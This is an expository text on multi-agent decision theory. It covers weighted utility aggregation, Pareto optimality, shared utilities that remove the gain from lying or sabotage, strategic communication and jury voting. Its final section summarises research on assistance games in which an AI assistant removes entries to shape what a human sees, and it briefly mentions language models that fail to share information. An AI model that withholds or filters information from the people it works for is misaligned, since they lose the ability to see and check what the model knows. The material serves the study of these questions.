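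Suppose a beach town scores 9 for sun and 2 for museums, and a city scores 4 and 8. One friend gives sun a weight of 0.7 and museums 0.3, and the other does the reverse. The sun lover's weighted sum is 6.9 for the town and 5.2 for the city, while the museum lover's is 4.1 for the town and 6.8 for the city. The friends share the same reward, which is the pair of scores for each place, but their different weights give them different utilities.

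Rădulescu and colleagues suggest averaging the friends' weights to find a default compromise. With weights of 0.5 and 0.5, the town scores 5.5 and the city 6, so the friends go to the city. This is the same as adding their utilities with equal weights, which gives 11 for the town and 12 for the city. Alternatively, the agents can negotiate. A shared reward vector at least lets them agree on what to rule out, because a plan that is worse on every objective is worse for all of them. But Rădulescu and colleagues also warn that an agent that expects to negotiate again may disrupt the agreed plan out of spite, to strengthen its position next time. A shared reward wouldn't prevent this.

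### Plans that no weights select

If the compromise is changed from (6, 6) to (4, 4) and the other plans stay at (10, 0) and (0, 10), the compromise is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan is better for one agent without being worse for the other. Yet no choice of weights gives it the highest score. If agent 1's weight is w and agent 2's is 1 − w, the compromise scores 4, while the other plans score 10w and 10(1 − w). At least one of those is 5 or more for any w.

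On a graph with one agent's utility along each axis, (4, 4) lies below the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). A weighted sum can only reach plans on the outer boundary that such lines form. Rădulescu and colleagues distinguish these plans, the convex hull, from the Pareto front, which is the larger set of all Pareto-optimal plans. A designer who tries different weights will never find a plan like (4, 4).

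Randomising removes the gap. If the team tosses a coin between (10, 0) and (0, 10), each agent expects 5, which both prefer to a certain 4, so the compromise is no longer Pareto-optimal. More generally, Critch and Russell (2017) prove in *Servant of Many Masters* that if a designer can mix policies at random, a policy is Pareto-optimal only if it maximises a weighted sum of the agents' expected utilities for some set of weights. This holds because mixing makes the set of achievable expected utilities convex.

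The team has to toss one coin together, before anyone acts. If each rescue robot tossed its own coin to choose a door, they would go to different doors half the time. Under a mixture policy, as Rădulescu and colleagues describe it, the team therefore selects one complete policy at the start of a run and follows it to the end. The average of 5 is taken over many runs, and in any single run one agent gets nothing. The weighted sum gives no reason to prefer the coin toss. With equal weights, (10, 0), (0, 10) and every mixture of the two score 5, so a team that wants the toss because it is fair needs a reason other than W.

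### Members with different beliefs

The fruit argument assumed that Ann and Bob give the coin the same chance of landing heads. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences* points out that Harsanyi's theorem fails if members assign different probabilities. Radner's definition of a team rules this case out, but real partners often disagree about the facts.

In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Splitting the cake gives each 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this policy before they see the cake.

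No fixed weights produce it. The robot would give Bob everything if Alice's weight was below a third, split the cake between one third and two thirds, and give Alice everything above that, whatever the colour. The Pareto-optimal robot instead maximises

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[u₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[u₂]

where P₁ is the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to what the robot has since observed, and E₁ is an average taken with Alice's beliefs. With equal starting weights, a red cake leaves Alice with 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob with 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 13.5, splitting it scores 10, and giving it to Bob scores 1.5. In general, weight moves towards whoever predicted the observations better, as if the owners had made a bet. If they share the same beliefs, both weights change by the same factor, and Harsanyi's fixed proportions return.

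Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested the rule in a simulated grid. One owner wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted goal 2 and believed that moves failed 20% of the time. The researchers first made every move succeed. The agent set off towards goal 2, but each success multiplied the first owner's relative weight by 1/0.8 = 1.25. After eight successes, that weight had grown about sixfold, and the agent turned towards goal 1. In a second run, moves could fail, and the first move did. The first owner had considered failure impossible, so their weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

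Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing owner would expect at each point. In the first run, the second owner's expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. A losing owner may be tempted to withdraw, so the bet needs some means of enforcement. The theorem also assumes that the owners know each other's beliefs and still disagree, because they would have nothing to bet on if discussion resolved the difference.

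The bet may not be a good deal. Alice expects 27 from it because she expects Bob to get only 3, and Bob expects the reverse. Whatever the true chance of a red cake, the bet yields a total utility of 30, compared with 40 for splitting the cake. Greaves cites an argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont that a group should defer to its members' tastes but need not defer to their beliefs about facts. On that view, Alice and Bob's agreement rests on a mistake by at least one of them and needn't bind the group.

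Mongin and Pivato (2016) describe the underlying conflict between respecting what a group's members unanimously prefer before they know the facts and applying the group's own decision rule to how well off they will be afterwards. A group can do both if everyone accepts the same probabilities, but not otherwise. For a team of robots, it is usually easier to give them all the same prior beliefs. Letting a member's weight depend on the evidence could also give that member a reason to distort the evidence.

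Fixed weights are also a problem when agents discount future rewards at different rates. Suppose one agent halves the value of a reward for each step of delay, and another reduces it by a tenth. A reward five steps away is worth about 3% of its full value to the first agent and 59% to the second, so the effective weights have shifted heavily towards the second, more patient agent. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences* concludes that the combined reward must then depend on history, whereas the reward in a Dec-POMDP depends only on the current state and actions.

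### Fairness and the alternatives to adding

A team can share a function other than a sum. Max-min chooses the plan under which the worst-off member does best. The philosopher John Rawls argued for a principle of this kind. *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark, 1980) describes it and utilitarianism as the two rules that had received the most attention. The Nash product, from John Nash's theory of bargaining, multiplies together the members' gains over what each would get without an agreement. If both agents would get zero without an agreement, the sum, max-min and the Nash product can each choose a different plan.

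| Plan | Sum | Smaller utility | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 2) | **14** | 2 | 24 |
| (8, 5) | 13 | 5 | **40** |
| (6, 6) | 12 | **6** | 36 |

The sum does not account for how utility is distributed among the agents. Under max-min, the slightest gain for the worst-off agent would justify any loss to agent 1. The product falls between the two.

The designer also needs different information for each rule. Multiplying agent 2's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the Nash choice stays the same. In this example, the same change moves the sum's choice to (6, 6) and the max-min choice to (12, 2). Adding 10 to each of agent 2's utilities doesn't change the sum's choice but moves the other two to (12, 2). So the designer has to compare the agents' units to use the sum, know each agent's fallback to use the Nash product, and compare how well off the agents are to use max-min.

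Rădulescu and colleagues describe a milder standard of fairness, Lorenz optimality. It treats a transfer from a better-off agent to a worse-off one as an improvement if the total stays the same and the transfer is no larger than the gap between them. This standard would rule out (12, 2) if (7, 7) were available, but it keeps all three plans in the table because the more equal ones have smaller totals. The agents then have to negotiate which plan to choose.

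When outcomes are uncertain, a group that replaces the weighted sum with another rule gives up either the stronger Pareto condition or expected utility theory. In the earlier example, the group chooses between a certain (4, 4) and a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). If it applies max-min to each outcome, the toss scores 0 because one member always ends up with nothing. The group then chooses (4, 4) even though both members prefer the toss, which violates the Pareto condition. If it instead applies max-min to the members' expected utilities, the toss scores 5 and wins. But once the coin has landed, the worse-off member has 0 and the group would toss again under the same rule, which is inconsistent with expected utility theory. The Nash product has the same problem, since the toss scores 0 when the product is applied to each outcome and 25 when it is applied to expected utilities, compared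 with 16 for (4, 4).

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group may reasonably reject expected utility here, because tossing a coin for something only one member can have is fairer than simply giving it to a chosen member. A team that agrees with him should at least commit to a single toss.

A designer can favour the worse off and still add utilities by building some concern for equality into the individual utilities. Blackorby and colleagues suppose that well-being has an objective scale that allows comparisons between people. Harsanyi's premises then lead to a sum of transformed well-being, where the transformation can be any continuous increasing function. In their model, the plain sum of well-being follows only if the group lacks some of this information, an assumption they call "quite arbitrary". If the transformation is the square root, the plans in the table score about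 4.88, 5.06 and 4.90, so (8, 5) wins, as it does under the Nash product.

A weighted sum has a practical advantage over max-min because it can be calculated one step at a time. Suppose two agents receive (10, 0) at the first step and (0, 10) at the second. Each ends up with 10, so the smaller total is 10, but the smaller reward is 0 at both steps. A planner that rewarded the team with the smaller number at each step would miss this fair plan. It could keep running totals as part of the state and reward the team at the end, but that greatly enlarges the problem. Rădulescu and colleagues note that non-linear utility functions typically make this kind of conversion to a single objective intractable.

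## Why a shared utility removes the gain from lying and sabotage

A group can combine its members' utilities into one shared function by adding them, multiplying them or counting only the utility of the worst-off member. If every member maximises this function and the group is already following its best joint policy, no member can gain by lying to the others. This can be proved for any shared function.

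### The argument step by step

Let V(π) be the team utility that the agents can expect from the joint policy π.

1. A joint policy contains one rule for each agent, and the rule covers what the agent says as well as what it does. A false report is therefore a change to one agent's rule.
2. Choose a joint policy π* for which V is as high as possible. At least one exists, because there are only finitely many deterministic joint policies, and choosing among them at random can't beat the best one.
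3. Suppose one agent switches to another rule and everyone else keeps theirs. The agents are now following a different joint policy, π′. Since no joint policy has a higher value than π*, V(π′) ≤ V(π*).
4. The agent's own utility is V, so its gain from the switch is V(π′) − V(π*), which is zero or less.
5. The same holds for every other agent, so π* is a Nash equilibrium.

In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) credit this to Marschak and Radner's 1972 book and call it an "obvious point".

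These steps apply to any optimal policy, whatever messages it contains, so a conclusion about honesty needs one more premise. Pynadath and Tambe showed that when messages are free, a policy of full and truthful reporting, combined with the best use of the reports, is optimal. By step 5, no agent then gains from a false report while the others follow that policy.

The argument still holds if V includes a penalty for each message. The best policy may then leave some agents silent, and none of them would gain by sending a message.

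Lying doesn't become worthwhile once an agent has made its observations, because its rule has a separate entry for each history of observations. Suppose an agent that had seen history h could raise the expected team utility by g if it lied from then on. Writing this lie into its rule would raise V by P(h) × g, where P(h) is the probability of that history. V is already at its maximum, so g can't be positive for any history that could occur.

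The result holds only if the policy is optimal, the other agents keep to their parts of it, and the agent's utility really is V. An agent may not meet the last condition if its designer merely intended it to maximise V, and it does not meet it if its beliefs differ from those behind V. Agents also gain nothing by colluding, because if several change their rules together, the value of the resulting joint policy is still at most V(π*).

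### What a false report does in the tiger problem

In the two-step tiger problem with free messages, the honest plan is optimal and has an expected total reward of 10.815. Both agents listen, then tell each other what they heard. If both heard the tiger behind the same door, they open the other door. Otherwise, they listen again.

Suppose A reverses its report, saying "right" when it heard the tiger on the left. B reports truthfully and believes A. B therefore listens again when the sounds match, thinking they differ, and opens a door when they differ, thinking they match. A knows this and chooses its own best second action accordingly.

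| What the agents heard | Probability | B's second action | A's best reply | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both heard correctly | 0.7225 | listens | opens the door opposite the sound | 0.7225 × 9 = 6.5025 |
| Both heard wrongly | 0.0225 | listens | opens the door opposite the sound | 0.0225 × (−101) = −2.2725 |
| Different sounds | 0.255 | opens the door opposite its own sound | opens the same door as B | 0.255 × (−15) = −3.825 |

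In the first two rows A can't tell which case it is in, but opening the door alone is worth about 5.7 on average, compared with −2 for listening again. In the last row B is about to open a door at even odds. Joining B is worth −15 on average, like any blind guess they make together, while letting B go alone is worth −46 and opening the other door −100. With the −2 for the first listen, the total is

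−2 + 6.5025 − 2.2725 − 3.825 = −1.595

so the lie lowers the total by 12.41, for A as well as for B. If A lied and then carried on with the honest plan instead of adapting, the total would be −9.5. If A always said "left" whatever it heard, its report would be true half the time and the total would be 4.61, halfway between honesty and constant lying.

The damage comes from the mismatch between what A says and how B reads it. If B knew that A reversed its words, B would reverse them back and the total would return to 10.815. Farrell and Rabin give the example of an applicant who says "swordfish" if her ability is high and "sauerkraut" if it is low, which works as well as plain English if the employer knows the code. A team therefore has several optimal policies that differ only in their language, and it has to settle on one. If a fault made B read "left" as "right", the agents would no longer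 be following an optimal policy, and A could improve the team's result by saying the opposite of what it heard.

### McLennan's theorem and identical agents

McLennan (1998), in *Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation*, applied the equilibrium argument to voting. A Condorcet jury theorem states that when voters want the same outcome but have different information, the group's decision is better, on average, than any single member's would be. For example, if three jurors are each right 70% of the time, independently of each other, their majority verdict is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

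That calculation assumes that voters are sincere, meaning that each votes as if its own information were the only information available. Rational voters might not do so, but McLennan showed that the theorem's conclusion still holds. The best joint voting policy is at least as good as sincere voting, since sincere voting is one of the available policies, and with common preferences the best policy is a Nash equilibrium. So whenever sincere voting beats any single member's judgement, some equilibrium does too. The votes in that equilibrium may be insincere, even though the voters share a utility.

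McLennan also showed that if the voters are interchangeable, the equilibrium can be symmetric, with the same rule for everyone. This matters for teams made of copies of one program, where the designer has to find the best single rule for all of them. The five steps are not enough here, because if one copy deviates, the new joint policy isn't symmetric, and the designer compared only symmetric policies.

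If all n copies follow the best common rule, no copy can raise the team utility by switching to another rule alone. Suppose one could, and that the gain would be g. Let every copy switch independently with a small probability δ. The chance that exactly one switches is about nδ, while the chance that two or more do is of the order of δ². If δ is small enough, the expected gain of about nδg outweighs any expected loss from several switching at once. This randomised rule would then be a better common rule, which contradicts the assumption that the original was the best.

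Emmons and colleagues extend this to local optima, where no small change to the common rule raises the shared utility. Even there, no copy can gain by changing its own rule alone, however large the change. This matters because learning algorithms that improve a rule in small steps may never find the global optimum.

Their example of two identical self-driving taxis shows how a symmetric optimum can fall short. One group of people needs to go home and another needs to go to work. The team utility is 2 if the taxis choose different groups and 1 if they choose the same group. If both taxis must follow the same rule and can't communicate, the best rule is to toss a coin, which gives an average of 1.5. Neither taxi can improve on this alone, since the other's coin makes both choices equally good. But the team would get 2 if one taxi always served the first group and the other always served the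 second. A joint change can therefore improve on the best symmetric policy, though not on a policy that is best overall. In simulations of random games with two to five players, Emmons and colleagues found that a joint change could improve on the best symmetric policy in 36% to 60% of cases.

A copy that considers lying may also expect another copy in the same position to reach the same decision, so the change might not stay one-sided. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes a proof that if two identical agents with a common utility follow the best symmetric policy, neither gains from any change, whatever weight from zero to one it gives to the possibility that the other makes the same change. If the other agent doesn't make the same change, the change is one-sided and can't help. If it does, the result is another symmetric policy, which is no better than the best one.

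Team theorists call a joint policy person-by-person optimal if each member's rule is the best reply to the other members' rules. For agents with one shared utility, this is a Nash equilibrium, so step 5 says that every optimal team policy is person-by-person optimal. A person-by-person optimal policy need not be optimal, as with the rescue robots that always go east and ignore the radio. Radner proved that it is optimal, under a technical condition, if the team's payoff is a smooth, concave function of the members' actions. A designer can then confirm that a policy is optimal by checking the members' rules one at a time. This method usually doesn't work for Dec-POMDPs. Aras and Dutech (2014), in *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs*, treat the model as a game with identical interests and point out that finding one Nash equilibrium is not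 enough, because the planner needs the one with the highest value.

### Sabotage, threats and bargaining

Step 3 makes no distinction between words and deeds, so it rules out a gain from sabotage in the same way. Suppose A reports honestly in the tiger problem but, whenever the sounds match, deliberately opens the door that B doesn't. Each time this happens the joint reward is −100, and the expected total falls to

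−2 − 0.745 × 100 − 0.255 × 2 = −77.01

which is A's own total too. Shirking also lowers A's result if it lowers the team's, unless the team utility counts the effort that A saves. If it does, the best policy already includes the right amount of rest.

To make a threat, an agent needs something to demand and a reason to carry the threat out. When the rescue robots had separate objectives, A had both. Suppose one person is in the east room and three are in the west. A, which counts only people freed from the east, can announce that it won't move unless B comes east. Giving in frees one person and refusing frees nobody, so B should give in if it believes A. B has good reason to believe A, because A gains nothing by going west and so loses nothing by staying put.

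If both robots count everyone who gets out, carrying out the threat would reduce A's result from three to zero, and even a successful threat would reduce it to one. A has no reason to threaten B, since the plan B prefers is also best for A.

Bargaining loses its purpose for a similar reason. Negotiators trade concessions because they rank the options differently, and a negotiator with a good fallback can hold out for more. Members of a team rank all the options the same way. They may still disagree about which plan has the highest value, for instance because one of them has miscalculated, but they can settle that without either conceding anything.

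A shared utility removes the gain from lying and sabotage only once it is in place. A designer who still needs the members' individual utilities to construct it may have to use payments that imitate a shared utility.

### Rescaled and slightly different utilities

The agents don't need identical numbers. Suppose agent i's utility is

uᵢ = αᵢV + βᵢ

with αᵢ above zero. Its gain from a one-sided change is then αᵢ × (V(π′) − V(π*)), which still can't be positive. In the tiger problem, an agent that receives a tenth of the team's result plus a fixed 3 points loses 1.241 by reversing its report, and an agent that receives five times the result loses 62.05. If αᵢ is zero, the agent doesn't care whether it lies. If αᵢ is negative, the agent is malicious and gains in proportion to the damage.

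The rescaling has to be linear. Suppose A's utility equals the team's total, except that A multiplies any total below −50 by twenty. A still ranks certain outcomes as the team does. Listening and then meeting the tiger together gives a total of −52, which A counts as −1,040, while listening and then finding the treasure together gives 18. After two matching sounds, opening the door together is worth about 0.97 × 18 − 0.03 × 1,040 = −13.7 to A. Listening again gives −4, so A would rather both agents did that, and the team's best policy is no longer A's best policy.

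A small difference in utilities allows only a small gain. If A's utility for any joint policy is within ε of V, then

u_A(π′) ≤ V(π′) + ε ≤ V(π*) + ε ≤ u_A(π*) + 2ε

so no change by A alone can gain it more than 2ε. Emmons and colleagues prove a similar bound for symmetric local optima, with a constant that depends on the game in place of the 2. In the tiger problem the margin is wide. A private reward for lying would have to exceed 12.41 points before A did better by reversing its report.

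Agents can be honest even without sharing a utility. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, an employer can give Sally a demanding or an undemanding job. If her ability is high and she gets the demanding job, she receives 2 and the employer 1. If her ability is low and she gets the undemanding job, she receives 1 and the employer 3. Both receive 0 from a mismatch. Their utilities differ even after rescaling, but they agree on the right job in each case, so Sally has no reason to lie. If a low-ability Sally instead received 2 from the demanding job, she would claim high ability whatever her actual ability, and the employer would learn nothing from what she says.

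### What a bias does to reports

In the tiger problem and in Sally's case, the speaker can only tell the truth or a large lie. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) studies a speaker who can also exaggerate slightly.

Suppose robot A has seen an injured person at a point θ on a road one kilometre long, and every point is equally likely. Robot B has to choose a point a at which to stop. B does best by stopping beside the person, while A would like B to stop b kilometres further on, where A's owner has a depot. Their utilities are

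u_B = −(a − θ)² and u_A = −(a − θ − b)²

and b is the bias. If b is zero, the robots share a utility and A can report the exact position. If b is positive and B believes the report, A does better by adding b to the true position. If B learns to subtract b, A adds 2b, and so on. No exact report is credible.

Vague reports can be. If A may say only which stretch of road the person is on, the smallest available exaggeration could move B further than A wants. Crawford and Sobel proved that every equilibrium has this form: A divides the road into intervals and in effect reports only which one the person is in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself stands.)

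The intervals follow from one condition. Call their boundaries x₀ = 0, x₁, x₂ and so on up to 1. On hearing an interval, B stops at its midpoint. If the person is exactly on the boundary xₙ, A must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, or it would want to move the boundary. A's preferred point, xₙ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. As Wolitzky shows, this simplifies to

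xₙ₊₁ = 2xₙ − xₙ₋₁ + 4b

which makes each interval longer than the one before it by 4b. If the first of N intervals has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, and this must equal the whole road, which is 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N intervals are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

| Bias b | Largest number of intervals | Intervals, in kilometres | B's typical error (root mean square) |
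|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | A can report the exact point | 0 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0 to 0.133, 0.133 to 0.467, 0.467 to 1 | 126 metres |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 to 1 | 289 metres |

With a bias of 0.05, three intervals give 2 × 3 × 2 × 0.05 = 0.6, which is below the limit of 1, but four would give 1.2. With a bias of 0.25, even two intervals give exactly 1, which is not below the limit, so B learns nothing and stops in the middle of the road. Equilibria with one or two intervals also exist for the smaller bias, but both robots expect to do worse in them.

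A's bias also hurts A. Its expected loss is B's mean squared error plus b². With a bias of 0.05, that comes to 0.0159 + 0.0025 = 0.0184. If A could bind itself to exact, honest reports before it saw anything, B's error would be zero and A would lose only 0.0025. But once A has seen where the person is, it gains by exaggerating if B believes its reports, so B can't rely on a promise alone.

Even a very small bias has a noticeable effect. When b is small, B's mean squared error is about b/3. A disagreement of ten centimetres, or b = 0.0001, allows 71 intervals and leaves a typical error of almost six metres. Communication becomes exact as b approaches zero, but the typical error shrinks only with the square root of b. These figures depend on the uniform distribution and the squared losses. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) approximates the equilibrium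 for small biases in the general model.

Honesty survives a small bias more easily when the possible facts come in separate steps. Wolitzky considers a sender, A, who observes one of four positions, 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. With a bias of 3/16, A won't always be honest. If the true position is 0, reporting ¼ brings B within 1/16 of A's preferred point, while the truth leaves B 3/16 away. But for any bias up to ⅛, a false report that is off by ¼ leaves B at least as far from A's preferred point as the truth does, so A can report honestly. This limit is lower when the positions are closer together.

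An unreliable radio can't raise the best value that robots with a shared utility can reach, because a team with a clear channel could add random errors to its own messages if that were useful. But unreliable communication can help biased agents. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) models a channel that sometimes replaces the sender's message with a random one. It finds that, with squared losses and a uniform distribution, a small enough amount of this noise can improve the outcome for almost every level of bias.

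## When agents with a shared utility still withhold or misreport

When agents share a utility, honesty is an equilibrium if the team makes the best use of honest reports and its members can read each other's messages and start from the same beliefs. If any of these conditions fails, agents may misreport or withhold what they know even though they want the same outcome. An agent may also distort what a partner sees because it has no better way to tell the partner something or to learn what the partner wants.

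### Voting rules that make poor use of honest votes

Three jurors have to decide whether a defendant is guilty. At the start they consider guilt and innocence equally likely. Each then receives a private signal, "guilty" or "innocent", that is right 70% of the time. All three want the correct verdict and consider both kinds of error equally bad. The court convicts only if all three vote to convict.

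If the jurors vote sincerely, each following their own signal, the court convicts 34.3% of guilty defendants and acquits 97.3% of innocent ones. On average, 65.8% of verdicts are correct, compared with 70% for a juror deciding alone.

Now take a juror whose signal is "innocent". This juror's vote matters only if the other two vote to convict, since the court otherwise acquits anyway. If the others vote sincerely, both must have seen "guilty". The probability of guilt given two "guilty" signals and one "innocent" is

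0.7² × 0.3 / (0.7² × 0.3 + 0.3² × 0.7) = 0.7

so the juror should vote to convict. Austen-Smith and Banks (1996), in *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, used this kind of reasoning to show that sincere voting need not be a Nash equilibrium, even among people with a common preference for the better alternative.

This is consistent with McLennan's theorem that the best joint voting policy is an equilibrium, because sincere voting isn't the best policy under this rule. If one juror always votes to convict and the other two follow their signals, 70% of verdicts are correct, and no juror can raise that percentage by changing only their own policy. If all three must follow the same policy, they do best by voting to convict on every "guilty" signal and on about 31% of "innocent" ones. With that policy, 68.0% of verdicts are correct, but the court convicts 14.1%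 of innocent defendants, compared with 2.7% under sincere voting.

People do vote against their signals in such cases. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* tested groups of three and six. Under the unanimity rule, a large fraction of subjects voted for the equivalent of conviction when their own information pointed to innocence.

Insincere votes can help a group when a ballot offers only two options. McMurray (2022), in *Polarization and pandering in common-interest elections*, imagines candidates at 0.8 and 1 on a policy scale from −1 to 1. All the voters want the policy closest to an unknown best point. If they followed their own estimates, nearly all would choose 0.8, even in the rare case that the best point is above 0.9. But a single vote matters only in a close race, and a close race suggests that the best point is near 0.9. Voters who take this into account lean further towards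 1, and in a large electorate the better candidate then almost surely wins.

With three jurors, a better rule removes the reason to vote insincerely. Under majority rule, a vote matters only when the other two jurors disagree. Their signals cancel out, so each juror does best by following their own, and 78.4% of verdicts are correct. But if 80% of defendants are guilty, a juror who has seen "innocent" and whose colleagues are split should put the probability of guilt at 63% and vote to convict. The court would do better to convict whenever at least one juror votes to convict, and under that rule all three can vote sincerely. If a rule picks the best verdict for every set of honest votes, a false vote can't improve the verdict and may make it worse.

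The jurors can also keep the unanimity rule but talk before voting. Coughlan (2000), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, added a non-binding straw poll before the final vote. Suppose all three jurors report their signals in the poll and then vote for the verdict that most of the signals support. The final vote is always unanimous, and 78.4% of verdicts are correct. A false report changes the verdict only if the other two signals differ. In that case, it replaces a verdict that is right 70% of the time with one that is right 30% of the time. *Deliberative Voting* proves that, with discussion, all voting rules except the unanimous ones allow the same set of equilibrium outcomes.

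Coughlan found that the possibility of a mistrial can also restore sincere voting. Suppose acquittal and conviction both require a unanimous vote, and the court otherwise holds a new trial with a new jury. When sincere jurors all agree, they are right 92.7% of the time. A juror who has seen "innocent" while the others saw "guilty" therefore does better to force a new trial than to convict with a 70% chance of being right, unless new trials are too costly.

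The straw poll works because the jurors would agree on the verdict if they knew all the signals. Austen-Smith and Feddersen (2005), in *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty and Voting Rules*, describe a jury in which two cautious members would convict only on three "guilty" signals, while the third would convict on one. If the third has seen "innocent" and the others have seen "guilty", an honest report leads to an acquittal that the third doesn't want, so the third gains by lying.

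Jurors can become honest again under majority rule if they don't know each other's standards. A lie might then persuade two like-minded colleagues to convict someone whom all three would rather acquit. With 70% accurate signals, this risk keeps everyone honest if each juror has about a 43% to 57% chance of being the cautious kind. Under unanimity, a lie doesn't carry this risk because the liar can still block a conviction in the final vote.

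### Messages that nobody acts on

Discussion helps only if the agents act on what they are told. In the two-step tiger problem, suppose both agents send words at random, ignore each other's words and listen for the tiger at both steps. Their total is −4. If A alone starts to report truthfully, the total stays at −4 because B still ignores A's words. If B alone starts to trust A, and opens a door whenever A's word matches what B heard, the total falls to −6.75 because A's words are still random.

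This is a babbling equilibrium, like the one in which the rescue robots ignore their radio. Both agents would prefer to switch to the honest plan together, which would raise the total to 10.815, but neither can gain by changing its rule alone, so neither has a reason to start sharing information. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes language models that fail to share information even when sharing has no downside for them.

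Even agents that are willing to talk need an agreed code. Suppose the two agents come from different makers. One maker's agents name the door with the tiger, and the other's name the door to open. If the agents use different conventions and don't know it, each takes matching sounds for different ones and different sounds for matching ones. They listen again when they should open a door, and open different doors when they should listen. The total is

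−2 − 0.745 × 2 − 0.255 × 100 = −28.99

If the agents are equally likely to have the same convention or different ones, acting on messages yields about −9.1 on average, which is worse than ignoring them. The agents should act on messages only if the chance that their conventions match is at least 63%.

A single planner avoids the problem by giving each agent both the rules for sending messages and the rules for interpreting them. Agents designed separately need a common standard, or a few trial messages about something both can see.

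### The same goal with different beliefs

Members who agree on a code may still disagree about the facts. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study a decision-maker and an adviser who have the same preferences but different prior beliefs. Each knows the other's opinion but keeps their own. The adviser may find evidence and can withhold it, but can't falsify it because the decision-maker can check it.

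Suppose robot B has to choose where to stop for an injured person on a long east–west road. B's best guess of the person's position is the zero marker, while robot A's is one kilometre east of it. Both guesses have a standard deviation of one kilometre. The robots share the same loss, which is the square of the distance between the person and where B stops. A has a sensor that gives a reading half the time, and the reading's error also has a standard deviation of one kilometre.

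Because the reading is as precise as the initial guesses, each robot's new estimate is halfway between its guess and the reading. If the reading is s kilometres east, B stops at s/2, while A would like it to stop at s/2 + 1/2. In general, the gap between the stopping points they prefer is

(1 − ρ) × μ

where μ is the distance between their first guesses and ρ is the weight that they give to the evidence. In equilibrium, B stops about 0.15 km west when A shows it nothing.

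| Sensor reading | Where B stops if A shows it | Where A wants B to stop | A's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km east | 0.5 km east | 1 km east | show |
| 1 km west | 0.5 km west | the zero marker | withhold |
| 3 km west | 1.5 km west | 1 km west | show |

A withholds every reading between about 0.29 and 2.29 km west, because B then stops closer to where A prefers than it would if it saw the reading. B expects about 37% of readings to fall in this range. Because A may be hiding a western reading, B treats silence as weak evidence that the person is to the west. Che and Kartik call this the prejudicial effect. It also hurts A when A has no reading, because A can't prove that it has none.

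When A withholds a reading, it believes it is helping B reach the person. Che and Kartik show that the adviser discloses everything only if there is no gap between the decisions the two agents prefer. A designer can close the gap by giving both robots the same prior beliefs, or nearly close it with better evidence. If the sensor's error had a standard deviation of 100 metres instead of one kilometre, the robots' preferred stopping points would be only about ten metres apart.

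Disagreement has an advantage when the adviser alone must make the effort to find the evidence. Koriyama and Szentes (2009), in *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, point out that members with no conflict of interest can easily pool their information, but may leave others to collect it. With the jurors' 70% accurate signals and even prior odds, a second signal doesn't improve the verdict, because it either confirms the first or leaves the odds even. A juror who expects exactly one colleague to pay attention therefore can't make the verdict more accurate by paying attention too.

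An adviser who disagrees with the decision-maker has an extra reason to search for evidence, because they expect it to move the decision-maker towards their own view. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) proves more generally that when two people start with different beliefs, each expects better evidence to move the other's beliefs closer to their own, on average.

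If B could see every sensor reading directly, a reading would be worth 0.5 to A if A shared B's first guess, only because it reduces uncertainty. With A's actual first guess, the same reading is worth 1.25, because A also expects it to move B's stopping point east. Che and Kartik conclude that a decision-maker who can choose among advisers does best with one who disagrees at least slightly. This advice suits an employer who can't observe effort, but a designer who can program a robot to search doesn't need the disagreement.

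### Assistants that hide what they see

An assistance game is a Dec-POMDP with two agents, a human and an AI assistant, in which both receive the same reward but only the human knows the reward function. The hidden information can be anything about the goal. *AssistanceZero* (2025) suggests that, for a programming task, it could be a set of tests that the finished code should pass.

In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2024), Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues asked whether an optimal assistant would ever obstruct the human's view. They define an action as observation-interfering if another action would have the same effect on the world and the reward but give the human a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first by discarding details or adding noise, without knowing the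 true state.

In one of their examples, a human asks a computer which versions of CUDA, a package for running programs on graphics processors, are available to install. Only some work with the other software on the machine. The assistant knows which ones do, but it can only remove entries from the list. The reward is 1 if the human installs a version that works and 0 otherwise. If four versions are available and one works, a human choosing at random from the full list succeeds a quarter of the time. If the assistant removes the other three, the human always succeeds, even if they assume the list is complete.

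The short list is less informative than the full one to a human who knows only that entries are missing, but more informative to one who knows that the assistant removes exactly the incompatible versions. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant's policy as a whole, known to the human, doesn't interfere.

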